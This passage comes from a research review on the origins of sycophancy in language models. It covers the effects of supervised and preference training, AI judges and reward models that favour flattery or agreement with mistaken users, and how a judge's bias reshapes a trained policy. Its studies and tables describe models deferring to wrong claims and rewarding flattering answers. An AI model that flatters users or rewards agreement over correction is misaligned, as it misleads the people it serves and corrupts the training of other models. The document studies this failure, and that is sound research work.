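| SycEval | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 |
| Opinion test | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 |

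In all nine cases, the model's score before preference training was at least 92 per cent of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was an increase of about 0.3 points. If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, one would expect a clear rise across the table.

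The larger changes came earlier, but they varied by test. On the ELEPHANT measures, scores rose by about 27 to 35 points between the pretrained model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, even after the researchers excluded incoherent answers from the pretrained models. On SycEval, the pretrained models gave in to challenges more often than the fine-tuned ones. The pretrained models' SycEval scores are harder to interpret, because a model that follows conversations poorly may abandon an answer without deferring to anyone.

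These results weaken the claim that preference training creates most of the sycophancy in a finished model, but they are weaker evidence that it has no effect. SmolLM3 already sided with the user in 91.8 per cent of opinion answers, which left little room for an increase. The results also differ by model family. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, whose score rose on every test. The fourth and largest, 7.2 points, was in Tülu 3's opinion score.

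The averages also hide changes that offset each other. One part of the ELEPHANT test uses posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. After preference training, OLMo 3 emotionally validated these posters in 87.6 per cent of replies, up from 74.0, and avoided direct guidance in 83.9 per cent, up from 65.8. But it accepted the poster's framing in only 70.5 per cent, down from 87.7. Of these three measures, the average in the table includes only emotional validation.

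OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This stage typically rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, so it is not obvious why it would teach a model to side with a user's politics. Tülu 3 went through the same kind of stage and its opinion score rose by only 1.5 points, so the cause may be specific to OLMo 3's training. Yang and colleagues could not examine the answers OLMo 3 learned from at this stage because its developers released only the prompts and rewards. A developer who checks for sycophancy only before and after preference training would miss this increase.

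### What the preference pairs reward

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for an answer that agrees with the user and for one that disagrees. The average difference between the two gives a direction v̂ associated with sycophancy. Each training example x then gets a score for how far its average activations ā(x) lie along that direction, relative to the average μ for all the training data:

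s(x) = ( ā(x) − μ ) · v̂

By this measure, preference data and supervised data scored about equally in SmolLM3, preference data scored higher in OLMo 3, and supervised data scored higher in Tülu 3. In every family, the four highest-scoring individual datasets were supervised. Training also used 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference pairs. Yang and colleagues concluded that most of a model's exposure to sycophantic text comes from supervised fine-tuning.

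However, exposure means something different in preference training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, so the average level of flattery in them matters. Preference training teaches it to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. If both are equally flattering, the pair gives the model no reason to flatter more, however high the two answers score. The relevant quantity is the difference

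Δ = s(chosen) − s(rejected).

This difference was positive in all three families, at +0.025 for SmolLM3, +0.020 for OLMo 3 and +0.021 for Tülu 3, and the 95 per cent intervals excluded zero. The pairs therefore slightly favoured the sycophancy direction. For comparison, average scores for whole datasets in OLMo 3 ranged from about −0.10 to +0.17. The median difference within a pair in OLMo 3 was zero.

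This is evidence against reading the study as showing that preference data is harmless, but it is uncertain how well the direction measures flattery. The supervised dataset that scored highest for OLMo 3 consists of maths word problems. In a typical one, a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cows, and no user is seeking approval. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring text tended to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". When they strengthened the direction inside the models, the sycophancy of replies to 20 test prompts rose by 26.5 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3 at the layer used to score its data. These doubts also apply to the supervised datasets' high scores, so they weaken both sides of the comparison.

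It is also unclear how many of the pairs record human choices. One of the four groups of preference pairs for OLMo 3 is labelled "llm_judged", and one SmolLM3 set has a large and a small version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, in its name. These names suggest that models made or ranked some of the comparisons. If so, the small changes after preference training are partly the effect of AI feedback, and they do not show what purely human ratings would have done.

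To check human choices, Yang and colleagues scored about 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies, in which votes had identified the preferred one. The difference was again positive but smaller, between +0.006 and +0.010, and the preferred reply scored higher in about 52 per cent of pairs. However, people voting on Reddit are mostly judging replies to someone else's question, and the Chatbot Arena results suggest that users may be less demanding when judging replies to their own claims.

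### Earlier approval in model-written examples

Human approval could still be the cause even if most sycophancy appears during supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable share of the supervised data for these families, and that those frontier models had already gone through preference training. The researchers could not measure how much approval from that earlier training entered through the example answers, because the companies behind frontier models do not publish their full training recipes.

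Some of their results are compatible with that explanation. People responding to open-ended requests for advice offered emotional validation 19.3 per cent of the time, while the three model families did so in 65 to 84 per cent of replies after supervised fine-tuning. Open Assistant, whose conversations people wrote, scored lowest on the sycophancy direction among Tülu 3's supervised datasets. But neither result identifies approval as the source, because human writing also differs from model writing in style, which affects these scores, and developers may deliberately choose warm example answers.

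Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed more directly, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, that a model can pass on its preferences through text that never mentions them. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers so that some sided with one social group, such as Democrats, and others with an opposing group, such as Republicans. These teacher models then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers trained smaller student models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on these answers.

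To measure the students' opinions, Liu and colleagues counted how many survey answers matched the majority view of each group, n₁ and n₂, and calculated

agreement score = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

A score of 0.5 means a model is equally close to both groups. Students of teachers that favoured the first group scored higher than students of teachers that favoured the second. This held for every student model, set of questions and pair of groups, although none of the students' training questions asked for an opinion. The transfer was weakest for the Qwen student.

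The experiment does not establish that flattery is passed on in the same way, because these preferences were fixed answers to survey questions, while flattery is a way of responding to a particular user. In practice, flattery may be passed on more directly, since model-written conversations can contain obvious flattery and a model trained to imitate them will learn it. The experiment matters more for a developer who removes the visibly flattering examples, because it suggests that training on the remaining examples could still pass on some of the teacher's preferences.

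Another result from the same study may help explain why later preference training changed so little. Liu and colleagues took models that already favoured one political party and trained them on preference pairs balanced between the two parties. The models stayed close to their original leaning, but a further round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples removed it. If the same is true of flattery, a model that learns to flatter from example answers could keep doing so through preference training that neither rewards nor penalises flattery.

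The argument that approval enters through text also has a weakness, because a frontier model that writes flattering examples may have learned to flatter from pretraining or from the example answers it was trained on, as Yang and colleagues believe the smaller models did. In that case, the text contains flattery that no rater approved. To test this, one would need to fine-tune copies of a model on answers the same teacher wrote before and after its preference training, and compare how sycophantic the copies become.

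Because of this uncertainty, a developer choosing a judge can't assume that a model taken straight after supervised fine-tuning is free of the influence of earlier user approval. A pretrained model avoids that stage, but it isn't neutral either. Yang and colleagues tested three on the opinion test, and 71 to 72 per cent of their clear answers agreed with the user.

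## Does a model that flatters also reward flattery when it judges?

A model that flatters users could still be strict as a judge. A chatbot usually flatters the person who wrote to it, but an AI judge reads someone else's conversation and gets its instructions from a developer's script that expresses no view on the topic, so it has nobody to please. However, preference tuning also teaches a model which replies people like, and the model uses the same knowledge when it judges. If it writes flattering replies because it has learned that good replies are flattering, it should also choose flattering replies written by another model.

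*Beacon* (2025) fits the second view. It treats sycophancy as a "latent decision bias" that becomes visible when a model must choose between fixed options. A user can still be involved when a model acts as a judge. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) use a bet in which favouring the user leaves another person worse off. But a judge that supplies training rewards rarely has a user with such a stake.

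### Evaluators offered a flattering version

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the most direct test. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion and had GPT-4o answer each one. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to be more agreeable, by validating the user's perspective and echoing the user's language without going "over the top". Next, it rewrote the agreeable version to remove the agreeable language. Rewriting also changes a text in ways unrelated to flattery, so the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, aiming for pairs that differed mainly in how much they flattered the user.

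Three crowd workers in the United States or Britain judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority verdict counted. After the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, 85 of the 100 pairs remained. They asked the AI evaluators, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which response was better and told them to give the verdict before a short justification. The prompt contained no rubric, so the result cannot be due to written criteria that equate support with agreement, like those Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied.

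People chose the sycophantic version about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 to 85 per cent for the evaluators. With 85 pairs, the sampling error on the human figure is about 11 points either way, much smaller than the gap between the two.

The 50 per cent figure also doesn't show how little the people agreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 74.1 per cent, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, which works out to 19 unanimous votes in 85. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, or about 21 times in 85. The workers had no shared preference between the two versions, while the evaluators had a clear one.

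GPT-4o was one of the judges and also wrote both versions in every pair. A preference for its own writing therefore would not by itself explain the result, but it could contribute if the agreeable version was closer to GPT-4o's usual style, or if removing the agreeable language left the other version stiff. Most of the questions are matters of taste, so the experiment measures a preference for agreeable wording, not a willingness to reward factual errors.

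All three evaluators date from 2024 or 2025. OpenAI has since trained its models against sycophancy in conversation, which may have changed how they judge. No comparable figures appear to have been published for judges released in 2026.

### What the excess means for inheritance

Copying the taste of people like these crowd workers would explain a rate of about 50 per cent, leaving at least 25 percentage points unexplained.

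One possibility is that the evaluators turned a slight human preference into a consistent one. Suppose tuning taught a judge that people prefer the flattering answer 55 times in 100, and that this holds for every pair. If the judge always gives its most probable verdict, it chooses the flattering answer every time. A majority of three people with the same slight preference would choose it with probability

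3 × 0.55² × 0.45 + 0.55³ ≈ 0.57.

The judge would then look far more biased than the people it learned from, even though it had learned their preference exactly. In training, a developer who records only the judge's verdict gets labels that always favour flattery. Lee and colleagues recorded the judge's probabilities instead, which would have kept the preference at 55 per cent.

The reward models in the same study count against this explanation. Their choices were also all-or-nothing, since the answer with the higher score won, yet they stayed close to the human rate instead of moving towards 80 per cent. All four had learned from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 per cent of the pairs, so they were not simply reproducing human choices.

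The explanation could still hold if the ratings used to train the three commercial evaluators favoured flattery more than the Skywork data does. The crowd workers judged replies to other people's opinions, and people may favour agreement more in replies to their own messages, as the Chatbot Arena votes suggested. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic used ratings from people judging replies to their own messages, the crowd workers are the wrong baseline, but the companies do not publish those ratings.

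Otherwise the excess came from pretraining, example answers or some other part of the companies' training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI judges of that generation rewarded flattering wording, which is most of premise 3, but weak evidence that they learned to do so from raters, which is premise 2.

### Reward models when the user suggests a wrong answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that reward models are not safe from sycophancy, despite their near-human result. They tested five on common-sense, mathematical and general-knowledge questions with known answers. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no view. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

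The table shows how often, in per cent, each model favoured the answer that the user had suggested.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |

A model unaffected by the suggestion would score 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. The second column shows how much any added suggestion disturbs the ranking, which helps to interpret the first. DeBERTa, an older model, switched away from the right answer about 40 per cent of the time even when the user endorsed it, so much of its 63.3 per cent in the first column may be noise. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never switched away from a right answer that the user endorsed, but it favoured the wrong answer more than half the time when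 the user suggested it. Its errors depend on what the user believes, as one would expect of a model that rewards agreement.

AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B are both built on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, yet the first sided with mistaken users almost twice as often. Much of that difference must come from how their developers trained them as reward models. But the three Skywork models were trained with the same procedure and their rates still ranged from 23.7 to 43.1 per cent, so the underlying model matters too. Neither comparison shows that human approval of flattery is the cause.

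Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting a single direction from the models' activations, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. This result is consistent with the models having learned a general link between agreement and reward. Approval of warranted agreement could teach them that link, but so could other kinds of training.

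The two studies of reward models are compatible because agreeable wording is different from agreement with an error. A reward model can score a response no higher for praising the user's opinion about modern art and still give a wrong quiz answer a higher score because the user suggested it.

### The same disagreement in conversation and side by side

The experiments so far tested models only as judges. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared how the same model behaves in conversation and as a judge. They took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five datasets and collected answers with reasoning from several models. For each of the eight models they tested, they found questions that another model had answered differently. The tested model's own first answer was right in about half of these cases.

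In the conversational conditions, the user challenged the tested model with the other model's answer. In the judging condition, the tested model received the question, its own first answer and the challenging answer together, and had to choose the more accurate one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the tested model ended up with the challenging answer, averaged over the eight models.

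| How the model met the challenge | All questions | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, for judgement | 43.6 | 31.1 | 55.7 |
| User's rebuttal with full reasoning | 56.1 | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| Formal rebuttal with the answer only | 24.1 | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| "Are you sure?" followed by the answer | 53.8 | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| Flat statement of what the answer should be | 84.5 | 75.7 | 92.9 |

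The first two rows give the fairest comparison because both conditions include the challenger's full reasoning. The models adopted the challenge 12.5 percentage points more often when it came from a user. When their first answer had been right, the difference was about 14 points. Seven of the eight models followed this pattern, although the overall difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4.1 mini. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which adopted 37.6 per cent of the challenges in conversation and 46.1 per cent as a judge.

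The last row shows how strongly the models deferred to a confident user. Neither the flat statement nor the formal rebuttal with only an answer gave reasons, yet the models gave way to the flat statement 84.5 per cent of the time and to the formal rebuttal 24.1 per cent of the time. The formal rebuttal asked the model to assess the proposal alongside its earlier analysis, while the flat statement read like a user's own conviction. The models still gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but they abandoned three quarters of their right answers when given the flat statement.

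These results show that a model can give way to users and still judge better when no user is pressing it, but not that it would penalise another model for giving way. Neither of the answers it compared flattered anyone, and the question did not include a user's opinion. The judges were also told to choose the more accurate answer, whereas a general request for the better answer could let tone influence the choice. They still rejected their own right answer 31 per cent of the time, for reasons unrelated to pleasing a user.

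The published rates contain one hint of a link between the two roles. Across the eight models, the rates for the full rebuttal and for side-by-side judgement correlate at about 0.83, so models that gave way more often in conversation also tended to choose the challenging answer more often as judges. However, Kim and Khashabi point out that weaker models were more likely to face challenges from stronger ones. Better challenges would raise both rates, so the correlation need not reflect a shared tendency to defer.

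### Assessing a stranger and answering the user

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found a similar split on questions with no strictly correct answer. They gave seven models 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. In one condition, they asked the model to comment on the actions of an unnamed narrator, phrasing the request in five ways and taking the majority verdict. In the other, they presented the same posts as the user's own messages. GPT-4.1 then labelled whether each response implied that the poster had acted wrongly.

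Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised the narrator in 94 per cent of the posts, but it withheld 27.7 per cent of those criticisms when the narrator was its user, the lowest rate among the seven models. GPT-5 withheld 40.6 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B withheld 46.3 per cent. The models rarely did the opposite, criticising a user after clearing the same person as narrator. Llama did so in 4.0 per cent of the cases where it had cleared the narrator, GPT-5 in 3.5 per cent and Claude in none.

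Some of this difference may come from the prompts rather than from deference. The first condition asked for an assessment, whereas the second contained only the post. In the second, a reply that sympathised without passing judgement still counted as withholding criticism, even though the prompt added no request for judgement.

Li and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment by comparing replies to the user with each other. They added a system prompt describing the user's recent mood. On average across the models, the rate of withheld criticism rose by 12.9 points for a lonely user, 10.3 for a distressed user and 7.8 for a joyful one. Claude's rate changed little with these prompts, but it rose by 16 points when users themselves mentioned their distress in an earlier message.

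On 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, the models mostly responded to a user's negative mood by avoiding a position. Among opinions GPT-4o had disagreed with in the independent assessment, describing the user as angry raised the share of replies with no stance by 63.2 percentage points. The models still rarely endorsed outright the opinions they had rejected.

This is only partly reassuring about AI judges. A model that softens its replies to users can still criticise the same conduct in a stranger, and a judge deals with strangers. But Li and colleagues asked the models to assess the poster, whereas an AI judge assesses a reply to the poster. A model could recognise that someone acted wrongly and still give the gentle reply a higher score, because it has learned that good replies are gentle. If so, a user's distress might also influence the judge through the conversation in its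 prompt. The experiment did not test this.

### Graders that accept too much

A judge may also be lenient towards all answers, whether or not they flatter. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, examines whether models accept faulty mathematics. In one test, models grade solutions to problems that combine text with other material such as images. In the other, they try to solve problems with contradictory conditions. On the contradictory problems, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting behaved sycophantically 36.03 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 70.24 per cent when the researchers excluded samples beyond the model's competence.

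Those two figures come from a model solving problems, so they cannot be used as the rate at which GPT-5.2 would pass wrong solutions when grading. The same work reports that SimPO, a preference optimisation method, increased the number of sycophantic failures. This suggests that preference training can make a model more likely to accept a false premise, but not that it makes the model a more lenient judge.

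*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from truth-bias, the tendency to believe that statements are honest whether or not they are. It cites earlier measurements of truth-bias ranging from 67 to 99 per cent across early language models. A truth-biased model accepts claims by default, whereas a sycophantic one, on this account, agrees because agreeing with users earned reward in training. Someone who reads only the verdicts could easily confuse the two.

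### How each tendency affects the reward

The experiments conflict less if we distinguish between deference to the model's own user, a preference for flattering text and leniency towards any answer. A model can defer to its user without preferring flattering text, and vice versa. Kim and Khashabi's conversations and the mood experiment by Li and colleagues mainly measured deference. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the preference for flattering text, which a judge must have to reward flattery in another model's answers.

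A simple formula shows why leniency matters less in comparisons than in scores. Let a judge's score for an answer y be

s(y) = q(y) + t · f(y) + c

where q(y) is the quality the judge assigns to the answer on other grounds, f(y) is 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not, t is the judge's taste for flattery and c is its leniency. For a flattering answer and a correction, the difference is

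s(flattery) − s(correction) = q(flattery) − q(correction) + t.

A judge that is equally lenient toward both answers still ranks them in the same order, so its leniency cannot favour flattery in a comparison.

The result changes when a judge scores each answer separately on a scale with a maximum, as in direct RLAIF. Suppose the flattering answer deserves 6 out of 10, the correction deserves 9, and the judge doesn't favor flattery. A strict judge scores them 3 points apart. A judge that adds 4 points to everything gives both the maximum of 10, so the policy no longer gets a higher reward for the correction. Leniency alone would not teach the policy to flatter, but it could leave existing flattery in place.

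Credulity affects q(y) instead. If a judge believes the user's claim that antibiotics cure influenza, it will treat the reply that agrees as correct and the reply that corrects the user as mistaken. It then rewards sycophancy even if it has no preference for flattery. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call this kind of failure a judgement error. They use "judgement bias" for cases where something irrelevant to the task changes the verdict while the quality of the answers stays the same.

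Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, separates the two by starting with pairs of answers that people have already compared. The researchers add an irrelevant feature, such as flattery, and use a strong model to discard any pair where the change reverses which answer is better. They then measure bias only on pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the change. In their example of sycophancy, a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, and one answer corrects him while the other agrees with him. If a judge normally ranks the two decimals correctly but picks the answer that agrees, its mistake comes from bias rather than poor arithmetic.

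Fein and colleagues used a similar filter, so their figures are better evidence of bias than a raw count of wrong verdicts. The opinion questions that Bharadwaj and colleagues used also avoid judgement errors, since most have no correct answer. Together, the two studies make it likely that some judges and reward models favour agreement with the user for its own sake. It is less certain how strongly current AI judges do this when the user is plainly wrong, because the reward models were tested on factual questions and the prompted evaluators on opinions.

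### Judges from successive training stages

One could measure how tuning changes the agreement gap by having the same model judge the same pairs of answers to mistaken users after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after preference tuning. A limited search found no published study that does this.

The closest evidence comes from *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), which compares four released versions of OLMo 3 7B. The proportion of bias it measured rose from 35.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 46.2 per cent after direct preference optimisation and 51.5 per cent after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Much of the bias therefore came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. But these biases are not a preference for flattery when judging, and the pattern may not extend to other models, since SmolLM3 became less sycophantic on two of three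 measures after preference training in tests by Yang and colleagues.

Even a direct comparison of released versions would leave some doubt about the cause, because each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. Liu and colleagues addressed this by training models through five different sequences of stages. For example, some went straight from supervised fine-tuning to direct preference optimisation, while others had reinforcement learning in between. In most experiments, they balanced the data between the opposing groups in every stage before the last, so that the models entered the final stage with little or no leaning. They measured opinions in survey answers, but the same design would suit a study of judges.

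The pretrained version may not follow a request to compare two answers. Researchers can get around this by reading the probabilities it assigns to the letters A and B, as Bai and colleagues did. They would also have to check that this version reliably picks the better answer when neither flatters the user. Otherwise, a small agreement gap before tuning could just mean that the model was guessing.

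## Does the judge's preference change the model it trains?

A judge's preference for flattery affects users only if training on its scores makes the new model flatter them more. In theory, light optimisation has this effect whenever agreeing with mistaken users earns a higher average reward than correcting them. In the closest experiment, policies trained under opposite rubrics differed by about 3 percentage points in how often they wrongly agreed. Researchers have also varied how the judge itself was tuned, but they gave it a preference for a particular animal rather than for flattery.

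### How reward changes the policy

The usual training objective favours high reward and penalises moving away from the original model. Shapira and colleagues analyse the policy that strikes the best balance between the two. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the original policy gives answer y. The trained policy π maximises

E[ r(y) ] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over answers from π, and η is the optimisation strength. A larger η makes it cheaper to depart from the original policy. In the objective Lee and colleagues used, η equals (1 − β)/β, so their β of 0.05 corresponds to a strength of 19.

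At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires r(y) − (1/η) ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( η r(y) ) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(ηr) over the original policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The trained policy is the original one with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(ηr). Training can make a rare answer common, but it cannot introduce an answer that had zero probability under the original policy.

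Now suppose the user is mistaken, and let A(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user. The average of A is the probability of agreement. With E₀ for averages over the original policy, the reweighting changes that probability by

E₀[ A · exp(ηr) ] / Z − E₀[ A ] = Cov( A, exp(ηr) ) / Z.

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(ηr) than corrections, and negative if they have a lower one. When η is small, exp(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr and Z is close to 1, so

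change in agreement ≈ η · Cov( A, r ).

Because A is a yes-or-no measure, the covariance has a simple form. Let p be the original probability of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average rewards for agreeing and correcting answers. Then

Cov( A, r ) = p·m₁ − p·( p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ ) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

The sign of the last factor, the agreement gap G, determines whether agreement rises or falls at first. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when the model agrees half the time, and is only about 0.01 when it agrees once in a hundred answers.

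### A worked example

The exact result is easy to calculate if every agreeing answer gets one reward and every correction another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement:

new odds = old odds × exp(ηG).

If a model agrees with mistaken users in 40 per cent of its answers, its odds of agreeing are 0.67. A gap of 0.5 and an optimisation strength of 2 multiply the odds by 2.72, to 1.81, which raises agreement to about 64 per cent. With a gap of −0.5 and the same strength, the odds fall to 0.25 and agreement to about 20 per cent. The table adds two other starting points, with all figures in per cent.

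| Agreement before training | After, with a gap of 0.5 | After, with a gap of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 64 | 20 |
| 90 | 96 | 77 |

Even a slight preference in the judge can change the model considerably if optimisation is strong. At an optimisation strength of 19, a preference gap of 0.05 would raise agreement from 40 to 63 per cent, although a real training run may stop well short of the optimum.

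A judge's preference for flattery can also affect the model when training reduces sycophancy. Suppose the judge scores corrections 0.8 higher for accuracy but adds 0.3 for flattery. The gap is −0.5, and at a strength of 2 agreement drops from 40 to 20 per cent. Without the preference for flattery, it would have dropped to 12 per cent. A developer who compared the model only before and after training would see the improvement but not that the judge's preference had made it smaller.

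### When the average gap misleads

Rewards usually vary among answers of the same kind, and strong optimisation favours the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can reverse the direction of the change. To illustrate their construction, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is excellent, scores 5. Corrections then average 0.5, so the gap is again 0.5.

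Agreement rises at very low strength, as expected from the gap. But at a strength of 2, the excellent corrections dominate, and agreement falls from 40 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If the rare excellent answers were flattering instead, a judge that preferred corrections on average could still train a sycophantic policy.

A similar problem arises when a judge only picks winners and a reward model learns scores from its choices. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 65 per cent of the time, while the rest are so bad that they win once in a thousand comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 58.5 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.13 below that of corrections, because the usual loss fits differences in score to the logarithm of the odds of winning, which gives the terrible answers very low scores. A judge's win rate for flattery, such as the 75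 to 85 per cent that Bharadwaj and colleagues reported, therefore doesn't determine the average difference in reward between flattery and correction.

The derivation also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for a fixed reward. When Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to raters, they further assume unlimited comparisons and, in the simplest case, preferences that the reward model can represent perfectly. In practice, reward models learn from limited data and policies have limited capacity. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding praise for a user's poem might therefore change how the model responds to a user's medical claim, which the formula does not cover.

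### Tests with open reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the gap is positive in practice, using prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three open reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

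The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On most prompts the reward was higher for corrections, so optimisation should make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others. Style may also explain part of the gap, because the instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or more confident answers, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

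They tested the predicted direction with best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Raising N increases optimisation pressure without retraining the model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. They had measured the gaps on a different model's answers, so the prediction did not depend on reusing the same answers.

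Evidence from actual reinforcement learning was thinner. Shapira and colleagues compared one publicly released model, trained with reinforcement learning, with the fine-tuned model it came from, and found the released model more sycophantic. A single pair cannot show that the agreement gap caused the increase. Training may also have made the model hold its original answers less firmly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which covers 13 pretrained and further-trained models, reports that later training changes how firmly a model holds an answer far more than how far a user's claim moves it. The rate at which a model changes its answers reflects both effects without separating them.

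### Human and AI rewards in the same formula

The reweighting formula does not depend on where r comes from. The same scores would lead to the same optimal policy whether a person, a reward model or an AI judge assigned them. If the AI judge only labels comparisons, r is the score given by the reward model trained on those labels.

The same reasoning gives the effect of the judge's own tuning. The hypothetical judge described earlier had an agreement gap of 0.30 before preference tuning and 0.40 after it. At a strength of 2, a policy that starts at 40 per cent agreement would reach about 55 per cent under the untuned judge and 60 per cent under the tuned one. Preference tuning would account for about 5 points of the 20-point rise.

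Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for using feedback from explicit rules or models to avoid inheriting raters' biases. By their formula, though, an AI judge helps only if its gap is smaller than the gap in the human-trained reward it replaces. They did not test this, because they chose reward models trained on human comparisons and excluded those trained on AI feedback.

### Training under opposite rubrics

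Bhattacharjee and colleagues did train policies on an AI judge's scores. The policy was the small model Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, here eight. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the scores to rewards between 0 and 1. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group:

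advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four answers agree with the user and score 4, while four corrections score 3. The advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 5 and 1. A slight preference for flattery can therefore have as much effect as a strong one when the answers are otherwise equal. A slight preference matters less when the answers also differ in accuracy or clarity, because those differences contribute to the standard deviation too.

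The 30,823 training prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The researchers used only the users' messages, so the human choices in those datasets did not enter the reward.

The search for values that might make a judge favour sycophancy began with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values observed in real conversations with AI. Claude 4 Sonnet rated the risk that each value would encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For 200 values that combined high risk with frequent use, it then predicted which of two answers a judge that overweighted the value would prefer in 20 scenarios. For every value, it predicted that the judge would prefer the sycophantic answer in at least 55 per cent of scenarios. However, its prompt described how the value might cause sycophancy, which may have encouraged that prediction.

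The team chose 20 of the 50 highest-ranked values, covering different kinds such as empathy, courtesy and mentorship. The rubric emphasising user compliance favours answers that "never push back or express disagreement", while the one suppressing it favours answers that correct misconceptions. Many of the rubric pairs thus contrast a judge told to reward deference with one told to reward correction, a larger difference than a developer would normally introduce by accident.

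The researchers then gave each trained policy 3,328 test messages containing claims of known validity. They counted cases of inappropriate agreement, where the policy failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. The table shows how much more often this happened under the emphasising rubrics, and the difference on their 0-to-6 agreeability scale.

| Training step | Inappropriate agreement (percentage points) | Agreeability score |
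|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| 250 | +1.07 | +0.05 |
| 500 | +1.66 | +0.09 |
| 1,000 | +2.95 | +0.17 |

At step 1,000, the average rate was 39.88 per cent under the emphasising rubrics and 36.93 per cent under the suppressing ones. A policy trained with a neutral rubric reached 37.89 per cent, so about two thirds of the difference came from the emphasising rubrics. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 5.98 points. Narrative integrity, which rewards accepting the user's account of events, was second at 4.66.

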